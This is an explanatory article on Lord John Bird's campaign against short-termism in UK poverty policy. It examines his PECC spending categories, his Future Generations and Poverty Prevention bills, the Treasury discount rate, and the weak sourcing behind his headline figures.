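# Lord John Bird's case against short-termism in UK government policy

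## John Bird, the Big Issue and the campaign in Parliament

John Bird is a British publisher and anti-poverty campaigner. In 1991 he co-founded the Big Issue, a magazine that homeless people buy at a discount and resell in the street, and since 2016 he has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. His work with homeless people led him to accuse British governments of short-termism, or choosing policies for their effect within a few years at the expense of larger effects later. He argues that the state spends heavily on people once they are poor and very little on keeping them out of poverty, because politicians work to the next election and departments manage public money over short periods. Since 2019 he has proposed a series of bills to change this, none of which Parliament has passed. The best known is the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill (the Future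 Generations Bill for short), which he modelled on a Welsh law of 2015.

### Notting Hill, prison and the magazine

Bird argues from his own life and returns to the same few episodes. He told a House of Lords podcast (2023) that he grew up after the war in Notting Hill, then a slum district of west London, in a house where about eight families shared one toilet. In *Let's rewrite the future with a Future Generations Bill*, he remembers his mother running out of money on a Monday night and waiting for Tuesday's £1 family allowance. He compares this with government, arguing that planning ahead is nearly impossible for a poor family, but that ministers who could plan have also relied on one stopgap after another.

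Bird was in and out of custody as a teenager. When he was nearly 16, an officer in a boys' prison gave him a book and had him underline the words he did not understand, and within weeks he could read properly. He told business students this story, in a talk reported in London Business School's *Dismantle poverty, don't just throw money at it*, to show that the state had already spent a great deal on him by the time he learned to read. He also told them that it costs the UK £1 million on average to "produce" one Big Issue vendor. The school's account does not include a calculation for that figure, so it is best treated as a campaigner's estimate.

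In 1990 Bird's friend Gordon Roddick, who had founded the Body Shop cosmetics chain with his wife Anita, met a man in Manhattan selling a paper called Street News. The man bought each copy for 50 cents, sold it for a dollar and lived on the difference. Roddick put up the capital for a London version, the Big Issue, and Bird ran it. Critics sometimes point out that homelessness persists despite the magazine. Bird answers in the House of Lords podcast that his aim was never to end homelessness but to give people on the street a legal way to earn money, so that they did not have to beg or steal. He still calls this the greatest thing he has done.

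In a speech on 13 March 2020, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020), Bird told the Lords that he had spent 25 years trying to lift up people in crisis. He had realised only three or four years earlier that he should have been "preventing them falling in the first instance". He said he should have spent about ten of those years on relief and the other fifteen on "preventing the clocks breaking rather than repairing them".

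Bird dated the change much earlier in a 2022 interview, Hear This Idea's *Lord Bird on the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*. He traced it to the magazine's tenth anniversary in September 2001, when The Times asked about his plans and he gave the same answer about clocks. The two accounts are consistent if he made the resolution in 2001 and began acting on it in earnest in the mid-2010s; he told the Lords podcast that the move "took me a while". His stated purpose when he entered Parliament was prevention, as shown by the title of his early column *I'll use my time in parliament to tackle the prevention of poverty*.

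Bird told Hear This Idea that he was already in the Lords and looking for something to do next when he heard about the Welsh law and met Sophie Howe, the commissioner appointed under it. The language of "future generations" gave him a way to pursue through legislation an aim he already had, which he often describes as preventing the next generation of Big Issue vendors.

Admirers often praised Bird for thinking outside the box. In 2012 he concluded that they did so because the box did not work, and that he should get into it. He applied to join the House of Lords through the "people's peer" route, which lets members of the public seek a seat. After two interviews he took his seat as a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party group. He deliberately avoids taking a party's side, and has blamed Conservative, Labour and coalition governments.

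Bird declared his interest in the subject when he introduced a bill on 29 January 2025. He drew members' attention to the register of interests and said that he worked "in what is called the poverty industry", according to Parallel Parliament's *First Reading* (2025). Besides its magazine, the Big Issue has an investment arm that funds businesses with a social purpose. London Business School put the funds that the investment arm managed or advised at £130 million. The group Bird founded therefore has a business interest in how the country spends money on poverty, in addition to his own moral interest.

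### Prevention and the PECC classes

On 14 July 2016, a few months after taking his seat, Bird opened a Lords debate on the causes of poverty. In it he set out a scheme he calls PECC, for prevention, emergency, coping and cure (Parallel Parliament, 2016). He means it as a way to sort any charity, programme or budget line into one of the four categories, and most of his later proposals rest on it.

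Prevention stops people from falling into poverty. Bird's example was his own children. He paid for their ballet and violin lessons and took them travelling, and he told the peers that most of their own parents had done something similar. Emergency help, such as a hostel bed for someone who lost their home that morning, responds to a crisis that has already happened. Coping, such as a weekly benefit that covers little more than food, keeps poor people going without changing their position. Cure gets a person out of poverty for good. The reading lessons in the boys' prison are a fair example, though Bird says it took him another ten years to sort himself out.

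Bird cares most about the distinction between preventing an emergency and responding to one. He told the House of Lords podcast that during the pandemic, other groups were asking ministers for decent temporary accommodation for people who became homeless. Bird thought that was too late, because by then a child would already have lost their home, and probably their school and friends. His own campaign pressed for measures to stop evictions, and he credits it with helping to win government money for that purpose.

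Bird says that 80% of spending goes on emergency and coping. He has repeated the number for years without giving a source, and he has applied it to different things. In 2016 it was 80% of the money that "the Government and charities" spend. He told the business students it was 80% of the world's "social pound", and he told Hear This Idea it was nearly 80% of the work of everyone, anywhere, who intervenes in social problems. The figure is too loosely defined to check, so it is evidence of little more than where Bird thinks the imbalance lies.

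The boundaries between the classes are also unclear. In the 2016 debate Bird spoke of social security as a place where people end up after an emergency; in 2023 he described most of the benefits bill as coping. A payment that helps one family cope may keep another from losing its home, which would make it prevention in the second case. PECC can still prompt thought, but an official would have trouble using it to sort real budgets.

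Some listeners have taken the scheme for an attack on benefits. Bird denied this in the 2016 debate, and his proposals at least partly support his denial. He wanted people who cannot work to receive far more, suggesting, for example, another £1,000 a month for a friend caring for a wife with multiple sclerosis. But he also wanted able-bodied claimants to move off social security, partly to help pay for this.

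### What a private member's bill can do

Ministers introduce nearly all the bills that become law in Britain. A private member's bill comes from a member of either House who is not a minister. It must pass the same stages as any other bill: a formal first reading without debate, a debate on its principle at second reading, detailed scrutiny in committee and at report stage, and a third reading. It must then pass the same stages in the other House.

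Most private members' bills run out of time. The Commons gives them only a few Fridays in each session, opponents can keep talking until the day's sitting ends, and any bill unfinished at the end of the session lapses. A bill that starts in the Lords also has to wait behind bills that MPs have introduced themselves. It has little chance unless ministers find time for it or at least don't block it. The hosts of Hear This Idea estimated that fewer than 5% of private members' bills had become law over the previous decade or so. Some Lords bills do pass, particularly on technical and non-partisan matters, according to Westminster Brief's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* (2024), a page about one of Bird's bills. His bills are very different, since they would create new public offices and put new duties on the government.

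Members introduce bills partly because even a failed one can have an effect. An earlier bill of Bird's, on tenants paying more for credit than homeowners, also failed in Parliament. He maintains that it still helped tenants with a good record of paying rent to borrow more cheaply.

### The Future Generations Bill, 2019 to 2022

The campaign in Parliament started in 2019, when Bird led a Lords debate on how policymaking should protect the interests of future generations. That December's general election cut short his first attempt at a bill. He tried again, and the Future Generations Bill had its first reading on 8 January 2020.

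The Big Issue built a public campaign, Today For Tomorrow, around the bill. Geraghty (2020), in *Future Generations Bill is "the start of a movement"*, described a packed reception in the House of Lords that February, where Bird presented the bill to MPs and peers. Howe came from Wales to describe her job, and guests included Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green and crossbench politicians. Geraghty was reporting for the Big Issue, so the "rapturous reception" in the article is the campaign's own account. The list of supporters is more informative. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal cross-party body of MPs and peers, fully endorsed the bill, and Bird later became the group's co-chair. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, backed the campaign, and the bill drew on its research into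 how British policymaking represents people not yet born.

By then 72 MPs, including the leaders of all the main parties, had signed the campaign's Future Generations Pledge. That is a respectable number for a cause with no party organisation behind it, though signing a pledge is much easier than giving up parliamentary time. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, liked the bill but warned at the reception that private members' bills rarely clear "all the hurdles".

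The second reading followed on 13 March 2020, the day of Bird's speech about the clocks. Baroness Andrews (Labour), Baroness Finlay (crossbench) and Lord Balfe (Conservative) welcomed the bill. Andrews also guessed that the minister would accept the principle but doubt whether a law was necessary. The pandemic then halted progress, and Parallel Parliament lists the second reading as the last event in the bill's history.

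In the Commons, Caroline Lucas, then the only Green MP, and the Conservative Simon Fell each introduced a bill for the cause, but neither became law.

In 2021, the new version of Bird's bill came first of 25 in the Lords ballot that decides which private members' bills get priority. The Lords passed it on 4 February 2022, and none of his other bills on this subject has gone further. The Commons was the harder stage, and the government had already indicated that it was very sceptical, according to Hear This Idea. The bill fell when the session ended in April 2022, before it had completed its passage through the Commons.

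### The poverty prevention bills, 2024 to 2026

In his new bill, Bird dropped the language of future generations and returned to naming poverty directly. He introduced the Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill on 13 March 2024, which would have set up a government department to prevent poverty. The bill did not get past its first reading, and Parliament broke up for a general election about ten weeks later.

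He introduced the bill again under the new Labour government on 29 January 2025. This time he told the Big Issue that it did not have "a snowball in hell's chance" of adoption and that he was bringing it to argue publicly for prevention. The entry for the second bill, Westminster Brief's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* (2025), records no activity after the day of introduction.

In the meantime, Bird had also tried to amend government legislation. A peer who cannot get time for their own bill can propose amendments to a government bill, which ministers need to pass. In January 2026, Bird and a group of other peers tried again to write legally binding child poverty targets into the Children's Wellbeing Bill, according to a Big Issue press release.

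Bird's latest proposal is for a commissioner for poverty prevention. He announced it on 23 November 2026 in *Labour has got behind poverty prevention so should support my bill* (Bird, 2026), writing that the bill would enter the Lords "this week". He complained that about eight departments have their "fingers in the poverty pie" and wanted one person in charge of prevention. According to the headline, Labour has come round to his view, which would make this the first of his bills to have a sympathetic government. It is unconfirmed whether he has introduced the bill, because he wrote the column beforehand and no record of a first reading had been found by early December.

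## Why Bird says governments neglect the long term

Since he entered the Lords, Bird has asked why governments that promise to end poverty keep spending on its effects. The commissioner he proposed in November 2026 is his latest answer. He usually credits ministers with good intentions. He puts most of the blame on the electoral cycle, and some on the Treasury and on a habit of passing laws without considering their effects decades later.

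### The electoral cycle

Bird told ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, that politicians have to think in five-year electoral cycles when the problems ahead call for "five-hundred-year cycles" (*Big Issue founder submits Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, 2021). The figure is rhetorical, since no government can budget five centuries ahead, but the examples he gave, pensions, housing and transport, need plans that last for decades.

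In an undated Big Issue column, *There’s no time like the present for the Future Generations Bill*, Bird writes that a politician's "permanent job is to win an election". He says anyone who takes the job has to adapt to this, as a young ferry worker gets used to rough seas. He gave the Lords the example of a new MP who asked what his bill would do for a constituent who came to her with an urgent problem. Bird said he answered "Nothing", and then asked her what would have happened if her predecessors had dealt with the cause. His account is in Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), part of the official record of parliamentary debates.

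Bird insists that the MP was committed, which strengthens his argument. Her constituent needed help immediately and could vote at the next election. The people who would benefit from prevention in twenty years cannot come to her office, and most of them don't know they will need it.

Emergencies are also easier to see than successful prevention. Anyone can see a man sleeping in a station, but nobody can identify the man who would be there if he had not been helped years ago, so no minister gets credit for him. When Bird joined the Lords, other peers kept asking him what he would do about people sleeping in stations. He told them millions were already "obsessed with the crisis of now". He thinks people respond to emergencies partly because doing so seems to prove their humanity. In a debate in Hansard (2024), he traced the habit of "giving the poor more" back to the Greek philosophers and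 the major religions. He also recalled American schoolchildren donating food while hardly anyone asked whether poverty was falling.

Most of the money therefore goes on emergencies, and prevention gets small projects. In December 2025, according to Hansard's *Autumn Budget 2025 Debate* (2025), Bird asked why all governments have prevention projects that "never go mainstream". In 2024 he complained that ministers try an initiative, learn something from it and put it aside. He recalled that Tony Blair had promised him big things on homelessness before taking office. Blair's government then gave homelessness organisations a lot of Treasury money, which they used to build hostels. According to Westminster Brief's *Lord Bird*, he complained in June 2026 about the "scattergun effect" of policy, and in July he asked who in government was working to keep people out of prison.

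The neglected causes then produce the next emergencies. In the column, Bird compares them to a broken roof tile, which does more damage the longer the owner leaves it. In Hansard's *Budget Statement Debate* (2023), he gave the example of children living in hostels and other temporary housing. He bet "a pound to a penny" that at least a third of them would have problems with their mental well-being, and he expected homelessness to make it harder for them to hold good jobs later. He said the state should give poor children a "Rolls-Royce service" at birth, or it would pay Rolls-Royce prices until they died. Those later bills leave less money for prevention, which leads to more emergencies. If he is right, a government that puts off prevention until a quiet year will put it off indefinitely.

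The electoral argument explains why the same pattern could persist under Conservative, Labour and coalition governments without anyone acting in bad faith. But some of Bird's own evidence suggests causes other than elections. He says that charities and the public, who have no seats to lose, also spend mostly on emergencies. The peers who pressed him about rough sleepers don't face voters either. Pity and the visibility of emergencies explain their behaviour better, and a law that made ministers look past the next election would do little to change either influence.

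France also complicates Bird's argument. He told ICAEW that France has superb transport and one of the world's best healthcare systems because politicians of all parties and civil servants agree on long projects and stick to them. Yet French presidents also serve five-year terms. If Bird is right about France, elections make long-term planning harder but not impossible, and institutions can partly compensate. That claim is more modest than his line about five-year cycles, but it fits his aim of reforming a democracy from within.

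### The Treasury and the discount rate

Bird has much less to say about how the Treasury works. In Hansard's *Economy* (2022), he complained that debates on the economy are "never about breaking the cycle". A year later he told the Lords that the government had about £1 trillion a year to spend, or £1.2 trillion with borrowing. He said 40% of it went on poverty while Chancellors avoided the subject. He wanted heavy investment in getting people out of poverty, followed by a smaller state and an NHS that cost half as much. In the ICAEW interview he named public sector borrowing as a policy that affects several generations, but he did not say whether governments should borrow less to spare future taxpayers or more to pay for prevention. In December 2025 he described the Treasury as "hidden from sight" and unwilling to look closely at the damage poverty does.

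These complaints describe what the Treasury ignores, but none identifies a rule or procedure that causes the neglect. Baroness Bull, a crossbencher, came closer in the 2021 debate when she cited a Health Foundation paper that lists annual funding settlements among the pressures on governments to act for the short term. A department with a one-year budget has little reason to pay for something that will save money in ten years, particularly if another department will get the saving.

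Bird's tone had softened by November 2026. He welcomed the "good news" coming from government and told readers to watch what happened to the promise of prevention. A few days later, PoliticsHome's *Poverty prevention is the key to fixing the twin crises* (2026) credited the Chancellor with "a neat bit of prevention thinking" in the recent Budget.

Bird's allies have made the more technical criticisms. Hansard's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2020) records Baroness Andrews saying in the 2020 debate that governments were in thrall to a "Victorian Treasury whose only belief is in cost-benefit". But weighing costs against benefits does not in itself favour the short term. Bird himself weighs them whenever he says that keeping people poor is expensive. The result depends on which future benefits officials count and how much they discount them.

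Lord Whitty, a Labour peer, raised the issue of discounting future benefits in 2021. When officials compare a future benefit with a cost today, they reduce the benefit by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. If the rate is *r* and the benefit arrives in *t* years, its value today is the benefit divided by (1 + *r*)^*t*. A benefit of £1 million in 30 years is worth about £356,000 today at 3.5%, and about £99,000 at 8%. A scheme that costs £200,000 now and brings that benefit would be worth more than it costs at 3.5%, but less at 8%.

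| Discount rate | Value today of £1 million in 5 years | Value today of £1 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £951,000 | £742,000 |
| 3.5% | £842,000 | £356,000 |
| 6% | £747,000 | £174,000 |
| 8% | £681,000 | £99,000 |

Whitty said that from the 1970s to the 2010s the "official Treasury bill discount rate" was never below 5%, was usually about 8% and sometimes reached 15%. He put it at under 1% in 2021. But the Treasury bill rate is what investors charge for short-term loans to the government. Officials appraise policies with a different rate, set in the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of public spending. The Treasury cut that rate from 6% to 3.5% in 2003, and 3.5% still applied when Whitty spoke, so his figure of under 1% can only be a market rate.

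The Green Book rate also excludes inflation, whereas a market rate includes it. In 1980 British prices rose by about 18%, so an investor earning 15% lost money in real terms. Whitty's figures therefore exaggerate how heavily the Treasury discounted the future. He still had a point about the direction of change, because the 2003 cut in the Green Book rate roughly doubled the weight of a benefit 30 years away.

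*Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* (2019), a paper for the parliamentary group that backed Bird's campaign, also criticised the Green Book. Treasury guidance on transfers of wealth between generations let officials treat future generations equally only beyond 50 years, and the paper found no justification for that cut-off.

Discounting matters less for Bird's central concern than for climate policy or pensions. Stopping an eviction can save the cost of a hostel within months, and even after five years the choice between a discount rate of 3.5% and one of 8% makes a fairly small difference. The rate matters much more for early childhood support, because some of the benefits arrive decades later. If governments neglect cheap measures that save money quickly, the discount rate is unlikely to be the reason.

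### Laws with unintended consequences

Bird opened the 2020 debate by describing the destitute people he had passed in Westminster station that morning. He said that anyone who analysed their lives would probably find some past law or government decision that had put them there. He also claimed more broadly that over 40 years every side of the House had passed laws that later caused unintended harm. In 2021 he joked that he could call his proposal the "Hindsight Bill".

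Bird's main example is the closure of the psychiatric hospitals, which he dates to the mid-1980s under Margaret Thatcher. He says ministers wanted to modernise a Victorian system and save some money, and promised "care in the community", meaning treatment and support outside hospital, but that this barely happened. He and others had warned that the streets, prisons and A&E departments would fill up, and he believes this happened. Speaking from memory and without citing a count, he told the Lords in 2021 that about half the people the Big Issue worked with in 1991 were mentally ill.

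Two peers who supported his bill objected to the example. Baroness Watkins of Tavistock, a crossbencher, said closing the large hospitals was right and the mistake was not providing suitable accommodation in their place. Lord Young of Norwood Green, a Labour peer, asked Bird to choose his examples more carefully. He called the old asylums appalling places and care in the community a major step forward, though he agreed that the country needed more such care.

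The minister, Lord True, whose father had been in one of these asylums, thought the House had misheard Bird. Bird then said that he would never defend them, and that it was "indefensible to close something and provide nothing to replace it". He had likewise called them horrible in a 2020 speech and asked for therapeutic communities instead. He had been more careless in his opening speech in 2021, when he asked whether the country would have closed the asylums with a future generations law in place, and claimed that mentally ill people were worse off now than in the mid-19th century.

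After the corrections, Bird and Watkins make nearly the same argument: the government took away a bad service and did not pay for a better one. This is a fair example of a saving that leads to later costs, but a weaker example of a failure to plan. Enoch Powell, then the Conservative health minister, announced the end of the big asylums in 1961, and many were still open in the 1990s. Governments of both parties followed this plan for more than thirty years. If Bird and others warned of the results at the time, ministers lacked the will to spend the money more than they lacked foresight.

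Bird's example from the left is the Rent Act 1965. In the Notting Hill of his youth, the landlord Peter Rachman drove out tenants so he could charge the next ones more. Harold Wilson's Labour government responded by giving tenants stronger rights and letting them challenge their rents. Bird says many landlords then sold up and poorer tenants rushed into social housing. Councils had to ration it to the most desperate, and estates lost the mix of police officers, trainee teachers and pensioners that he remembered from his own estate. The sequence is plausible, but private renting had been shrinking since the First World War, so the Act can at most have sped up the decline.

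His third example, university tuition fees, held up less well in the debate. Bird blamed the coalition government that took office in 2010 for charging students and frightening off people from poorer families. Young replied that a Labour government had introduced the fees, and that far more working-class students went to university afterwards. They kept going even when the coalition raised the fees to nearly £9,000. Bird did not return to fees in his closing speech. He could still make the narrower complaint that fees move part of the cost of education onto the young as debt. Watkins noted that students now have loans to repay, unlike earlier generations.

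All three policies led to later costs, though Bird misidentified some of them. He has not shown that an official looking ahead in 1965 or 2010 would have predicted the actual costs.

### Where the percentages come from

In the 2024 debate, Bird gave his fullest account of where the 80% figure for emergency and coping comes from, saying that PECC "threw up" the figure. But PECC is a set of categories, and it cannot produce a percentage until someone sorts real budgets into them. Bird did not mention anyone doing this.

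In *We spend our resources on the poverty emergency, not the cure*, Bird (2026) recalls working out the categories overnight after a woman who wanted to give money to people in need asked for his advice. He calls the scheme crude and admits that it has holes. One of them directly affects the 80%, because emergency help, such as giving someone a home, sometimes gets a person out of need altogether and could then count as cure.

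*Lessons for a UK Future Generations Bill* reports an 80/20 split, credits it to "analysis by Lord Bird" and cites no document. Bird then used the paper to draft his bill, but it is not independent evidence for the figure because it relies on his own analysis.

Bird applies the 80% figure to different pools of money, and he also changes which of his categories it covers. A Big Issue column about his manifesto says that "over 80%" of what the government spends on people in poverty goes on emergency, and leaves out coping. He left out coping again in December 2025, when he shortened the scheme to prevention, emergency and cure. Yet in another 2025 Big Issue column, *This diagram shows exactly where the government is going wrong on poverty*, he calls the emergency budget "large-ish" and coping the "behemoth". If coping is the largest item, emergency alone cannot take 80%. Bird once started work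 that he hoped would move budgets into prevention and cure, but he told Big Issue readers that he had abandoned it.

In March 2020, Bird said local authorities had told him they spent 70% of their time making up for problems caused by poverty. He did not say which authorities, or how they had worked it out. In the same speech he suggested asking a bank such as JPMorgan to calculate how much of Parliament's time went on repairing the damage from earlier laws, which implies that he had no figure for Parliament then. In June 2021 he told the Lords that the House spent about 70% of its time "unravelling the damage" done by poverty, the loss of biodiversity, industrialisation and the closure of mines and steelworks. He gave no source for this, and he seems to have applied the councils' figure to Parliament.

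His estimate that poverty takes up 40% of government spending has a similar problem. That would be £400 billion a year, based on his own 2023 figure of about £1 trillion for total spending. In December 2025 he was astonished to hear a minister put the cost of poverty at £40 billion. The gap is so large that he and the minister must be counting different things. Bird includes half of the NHS budget, about a third of school spending and 90% of the cost of crime and justice, and he admitted in 2024 that these shares were "very much based on what I have been told". Nobody can check his total until he says which patients, pupils and prisoners he is counting, and how much less the state would spend on them if they were not poor.

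## Bird's proposed laws and offices

Several of Bird's bills would have required public bodies to publish the figures on prevention that he has never been able to supply. They would also have created offices to press ministers to plan for the long term. Until 2022 he put these ideas in a Future Generations Bill that covered all public policy. Since 2024 he has asked for a body concerned only with poverty.

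### The Future Generations Bill in 2020 and 2021

Bird borrowed the framework from the Welsh Act. Each public body would set "wellbeing objectives", such as fewer children growing up in temporary housing, and would have to meet present needs without making it harder for later generations to meet theirs. *Today for Tomorrow* (2024), a briefing by Carnegie UK, a charitable trust that welcomed the bill, traces that principle to the Brundtland Commission's 1987 definition of sustainable development.

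The 2020 bill would have required a public body that wanted to change its spending or policy to publish a future generations impact assessment. The assessment would have shown the public the later costs of a saving when the body made its decision.

Public bodies would also have had to report each year how much they spent on prevention, in four classes that Carnegie UK lists as primary, secondary, tertiary and acute. Primary prevention stops problems from arising in the general population, and secondary prevention helps people at high risk. Audit Wales (2025) defines tertiary prevention as stopping an existing problem from getting worse or coming back. Acute spending deals with the effects of a problem and does little to prevent future ones. A body that reported low spending on prevention would have had to defend it in public.

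A commissioner would have monitored all this, and a joint committee of MPs and peers would have given some politicians an ongoing reason to think about the long term. The 2020 bill would also have required medium-sized and larger companies to account for their activities, according to *Wellbeing of future generations*, a page by FDSD, a think tank on democracy and sustainable development.

Bird rewrote much of this for the 2021 version, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*. He dropped the general duty on companies, but a private firm that carried out public functions would still have counted as a public body, according to Bird (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*.

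A commission of several people replaced the single commissioner. Its members would serve for seven years, long enough to outlast the Parliament that approved them. Baroness Garden, a Liberal Democrat, still feared that a prime minister would make party political appointments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021). The bill already required committees to question and recommend candidates before both Houses approved them. But ministers would decide the commission's funding and staff numbers, which gives them a less visible way to weaken it.

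A citizens' panel of at least 50 people, chosen to reflect the population, would advise the commission. A third of the members would leave every six months, and none would have to seek re-election.

Within a year of each general election, a minister would publish a report forecasting trends and risks over at least 25 years, with each department's plans for dealing with them. The clause requiring this report covers "high-impact, low-probability risks" without naming any technology, and Bird wrote that he wanted the country to be better prepared for existential risk. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the official forecasts for the public finances, would then advise the Treasury on the financial risks to future generations, making long-term costs harder for the Treasury to ignore. An existing minister in each department would also have a duty to promote the interests of future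 generations and would be answerable for them.

Although the bill is meant to counter electoral short-termism, its 2021 version ties departments' objectives to the electoral timetable. Departments would set new objectives within six months of an election or a change of prime minister, and these would run only until the next scheduled election. A new government could drop all its predecessor's commitments except the national wellbeing goals, which ministers would set after a public consultation and review every five years.

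Both versions of the bill relied on the courts. In the 2020 debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Andrews compared the commissioner's legal powers to the teeth of Gnasher, the dog in the Beano comic. She also welcomed the public's right to use the courts. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, argued in 2021 that the pressures of the electoral cycle would prevail unless the duties could be independently enforced.

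### How a council could cut tenancy support

Suppose a council in England wants to close a service for tenants behind with their rent. The staff sort out benefit claims and agree repayment plans with landlords, so some families avoid eviction. The closure would save money this year, but the council has already published an objective to reduce homelessness.

Under clause 11 of the 2021 bill, the council itself would assess the plan, or publish its reasons for thinking it did not need to. In an assessment, it would look at least 25 years ahead and conclude whether the closure would affect its objectives. If the council expected harm, it could go ahead only after publishing a plan to reduce that harm, perhaps by keeping a telephone advice line.

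The closure would also affect the report on preventative spending in the council's draft budget. If the share spent on prevention had not risen, the council would have to explain why. It might be able to inflate that share, because clause 17 lists acute spending as a category of "preventative spending". Read literally, that would let the council count its hostel bills as prevention.

Anyone could ask the commission to investigate, including people who had never used the service, but the complaint would have to concern clause 6, the duty to set and meet objectives. A tenant could argue that the closure made the homelessness objective impossible to meet, or that the council had ignored its own assessment, which clause 6 requires it to consider. If the council had published no assessment, the tenant would have a harder case, because the bill's court procedure does not cover clause 11. The tenant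 would probably have to use judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge an unlawful decision by a public body.

The commission could review the council's work and recommend, for example, that it keep the service for families with children. The council would have to take all reasonable steps to comply unless it had a good reason not to or decided on an alternative, and it would have to publish its response. After six months the commission could investigate whether the council had done so. If it drafted a finding of unlawful conduct, it would have to give the council at least 28 days to comment. The commission could then ask the High Court to order the council to follow the recommendation.

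The tenant could instead sue the council directly, normally within a year of the closure or the proposal. A tenant who first let the commission make its recommendation, wait six months and investigate could easily miss that deadline and would have to ask the court for more time.

A judge who found a breach could grant any remedy within the court's powers that seemed "just and appropriate". The judge might declare the closure unlawful, or cancel it and make the council decide again. The judge could also impose a fine, at a level ministers would set in regulations. The commission, which brings the cases, would receive the money and so have a financial interest in winning.

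The council can more easily avoid an objective by revising it, which it may do at any time if it publishes the new version with an explanation. A judge will find little to enforce if the council has promised only to "support tenants". Lord Thomas expected the commission's recommendations to supply the missing detail, but the council may respond to a recommendation with its own alternative.

The bill would therefore have made the closure slower and more embarrassing, without giving the council any money to avoid it. Clause 7 would have required the council to consider how prevention helps other public bodies, such as the NHS, but those bodies would not have had to share the cost.

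### A ministry for poverty prevention

Bird's next proposal, UK Parliament's *Ministry for Poverty Prevention Bill [HL]* of 2024, was much shorter. It has five clauses and leaves out the environment, the 25-year forecasts and the court procedure. The prime minister would have six months to create the ministry. Its secretary of state would set poverty reduction targets for the whole government within a year, and then every year. Each target would need a deadline and a way of measuring success, and both Houses would have to approve it. The secretary of state would also report to Parliament each year on whether the government was complying.

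Bird wants to stop government departments from treating the causes of poverty as another department's business. In a January 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Bird debates involving the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), he compared the current arrangement to defending the country through eight separate ministries. A year earlier, he had told the Big Issue that his proposed ministry would "scrutinise every penny spent".

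Only an Act of Parliament could abolish the ministry or merge it with another department. Prime ministers can usually reorganise departments without one, as Boris Johnson did in 2020 when he merged the Department for International Development into the Foreign Office. A government with a Commons majority could still pass the necessary Act, but it would have to defend the decision in both Houses.

Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 bill would transfer work or money from existing departments. Benefits would stay with the Department for Work and Pensions, and homelessness with the housing department, unless the prime minister moved them. The bills could therefore add a ninth department to the eight that already deal with poverty. They also do not define poverty or set a penalty for missing a target.

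The yearly targets could encourage the short-termism Bird opposes. A target could have a distant deadline, but a minister who must set new targets and report on them every year has a reason to choose whatever reduces the numbers soonest. Bird did not carry over the 25-year assessments that might have discouraged this.

### Sorting four programmes by PECC class

In the 2025 version, also published by UK Parliament, Bird added a duty to report all government spending related to poverty by PECC class. The secretary of state would have to set up the system within six months of the Act. The prime minister would have the same six months to create the ministry, so its first secretary of state might take office shortly before the deadline.

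Officials would have to assign all such spending to one of the four classes according to its purpose. The programmes below show how hard that would be.

| Programme | Most likely class | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sure Start, services for families with young children | Prevention | Many of the parents were already poor, and help with finding work could be cure |
| Household Support Fund, money for councils to help people with essentials | Emergency | Repeated help to the same family is closer to coping |
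| Homelessness Prevention Grant, money for councils | Prevention | Councils also spend it on temporary accommodation, which is emergency help |
| Removal of the two-child limit on benefits | None | The same payment can prevent poverty, end it or make it easier to bear |

Sure Start is the easiest to classify. Lord Blunkett, a former Labour education secretary, told peers in 2021 that it was an attempt to invest for the future rather than the moment. The Household Support Fund is harder because councils use it in different ways. Baroness Sherlock, a work and pensions minister, said in July 2024 that some gave grants to other organisations, some gave people money and some gave food. Officials in London would need returns from every council to classify the fund properly.

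A more serious flaw is that Bird's bill sorts spending by its purpose, whatever the money later buys. The Big Issue reported that the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine public spending, called on councils to stop using the Homelessness Prevention Grant, worth £440 million in 2024–25, for "often unsuitable, sub-standard" temporary accommodation. Under the bill, a minister could truthfully report the whole grant as prevention, and so hide the imbalance that Bird wants the figures to show.

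The two-child limit restricted extra benefit payments to the first two children in most families. Without it, a larger family just above the poverty line may avoid falling below it, and one just below may rise above it. A family far below the line will still be poor but find it easier to cope. To split the total, officials would have to estimate how many families were in each position.

Six months looks far too short for the whole British government to sort its spending into four classes, given that Welsh public bodies have struggled with a simpler task. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can Newsletter Health and Well being* (2025) reports that no organisation the commissioner's office had spoken with knew how much of its budget went on prevention. The office started a pilot project to help them.

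Bird's 2021 bill handled the problem better by letting public bodies use estimates where they had no accounts and requiring them to justify their choice of category. The PECC duty would be more useful if Bird restored those rules, let officials divide a programme between categories and made them count what the money paid for.

### Binding targets for child poverty

Bird also tried to put one part of his ministry bill into government legislation. In June 2025 he moved an amendment to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill that would have made ministers set binding targets and dates for reducing the number of children in poverty (Parallel Parliament, *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate*, 2025). It was modelled on Scotland's Child Poverty Act of 2017. That October, more than 60 celebrities, campaigners and children's charities signed an open letter supporting the amendment, according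 to the Big Issue.

Bird moved a revised amendment on 28 January 2026. It would have required ministers to set poverty-reduction targets by 30 September 2026 and at the start of every Parliament, and to report on progress each year. Each government would have chosen its own targets, subject to a vote in both Houses. Ministers would have faced the results before the next election, which would have given them a reason to reduce poverty within the electoral cycle rather than asking them to plan beyond it.

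The revised amendment also required targets for deep poverty, meaning incomes far below the poverty line. Ministers had told Bird that targets tempt officials to help whoever is easiest to help. An extra £100 a week could lift one family that is £100 short of the line, or 20 families that are each £5 short. A government judged only on the total number of families in poverty would help the 20. A separate target for deep poverty gives it a reason to help the poorest family too.

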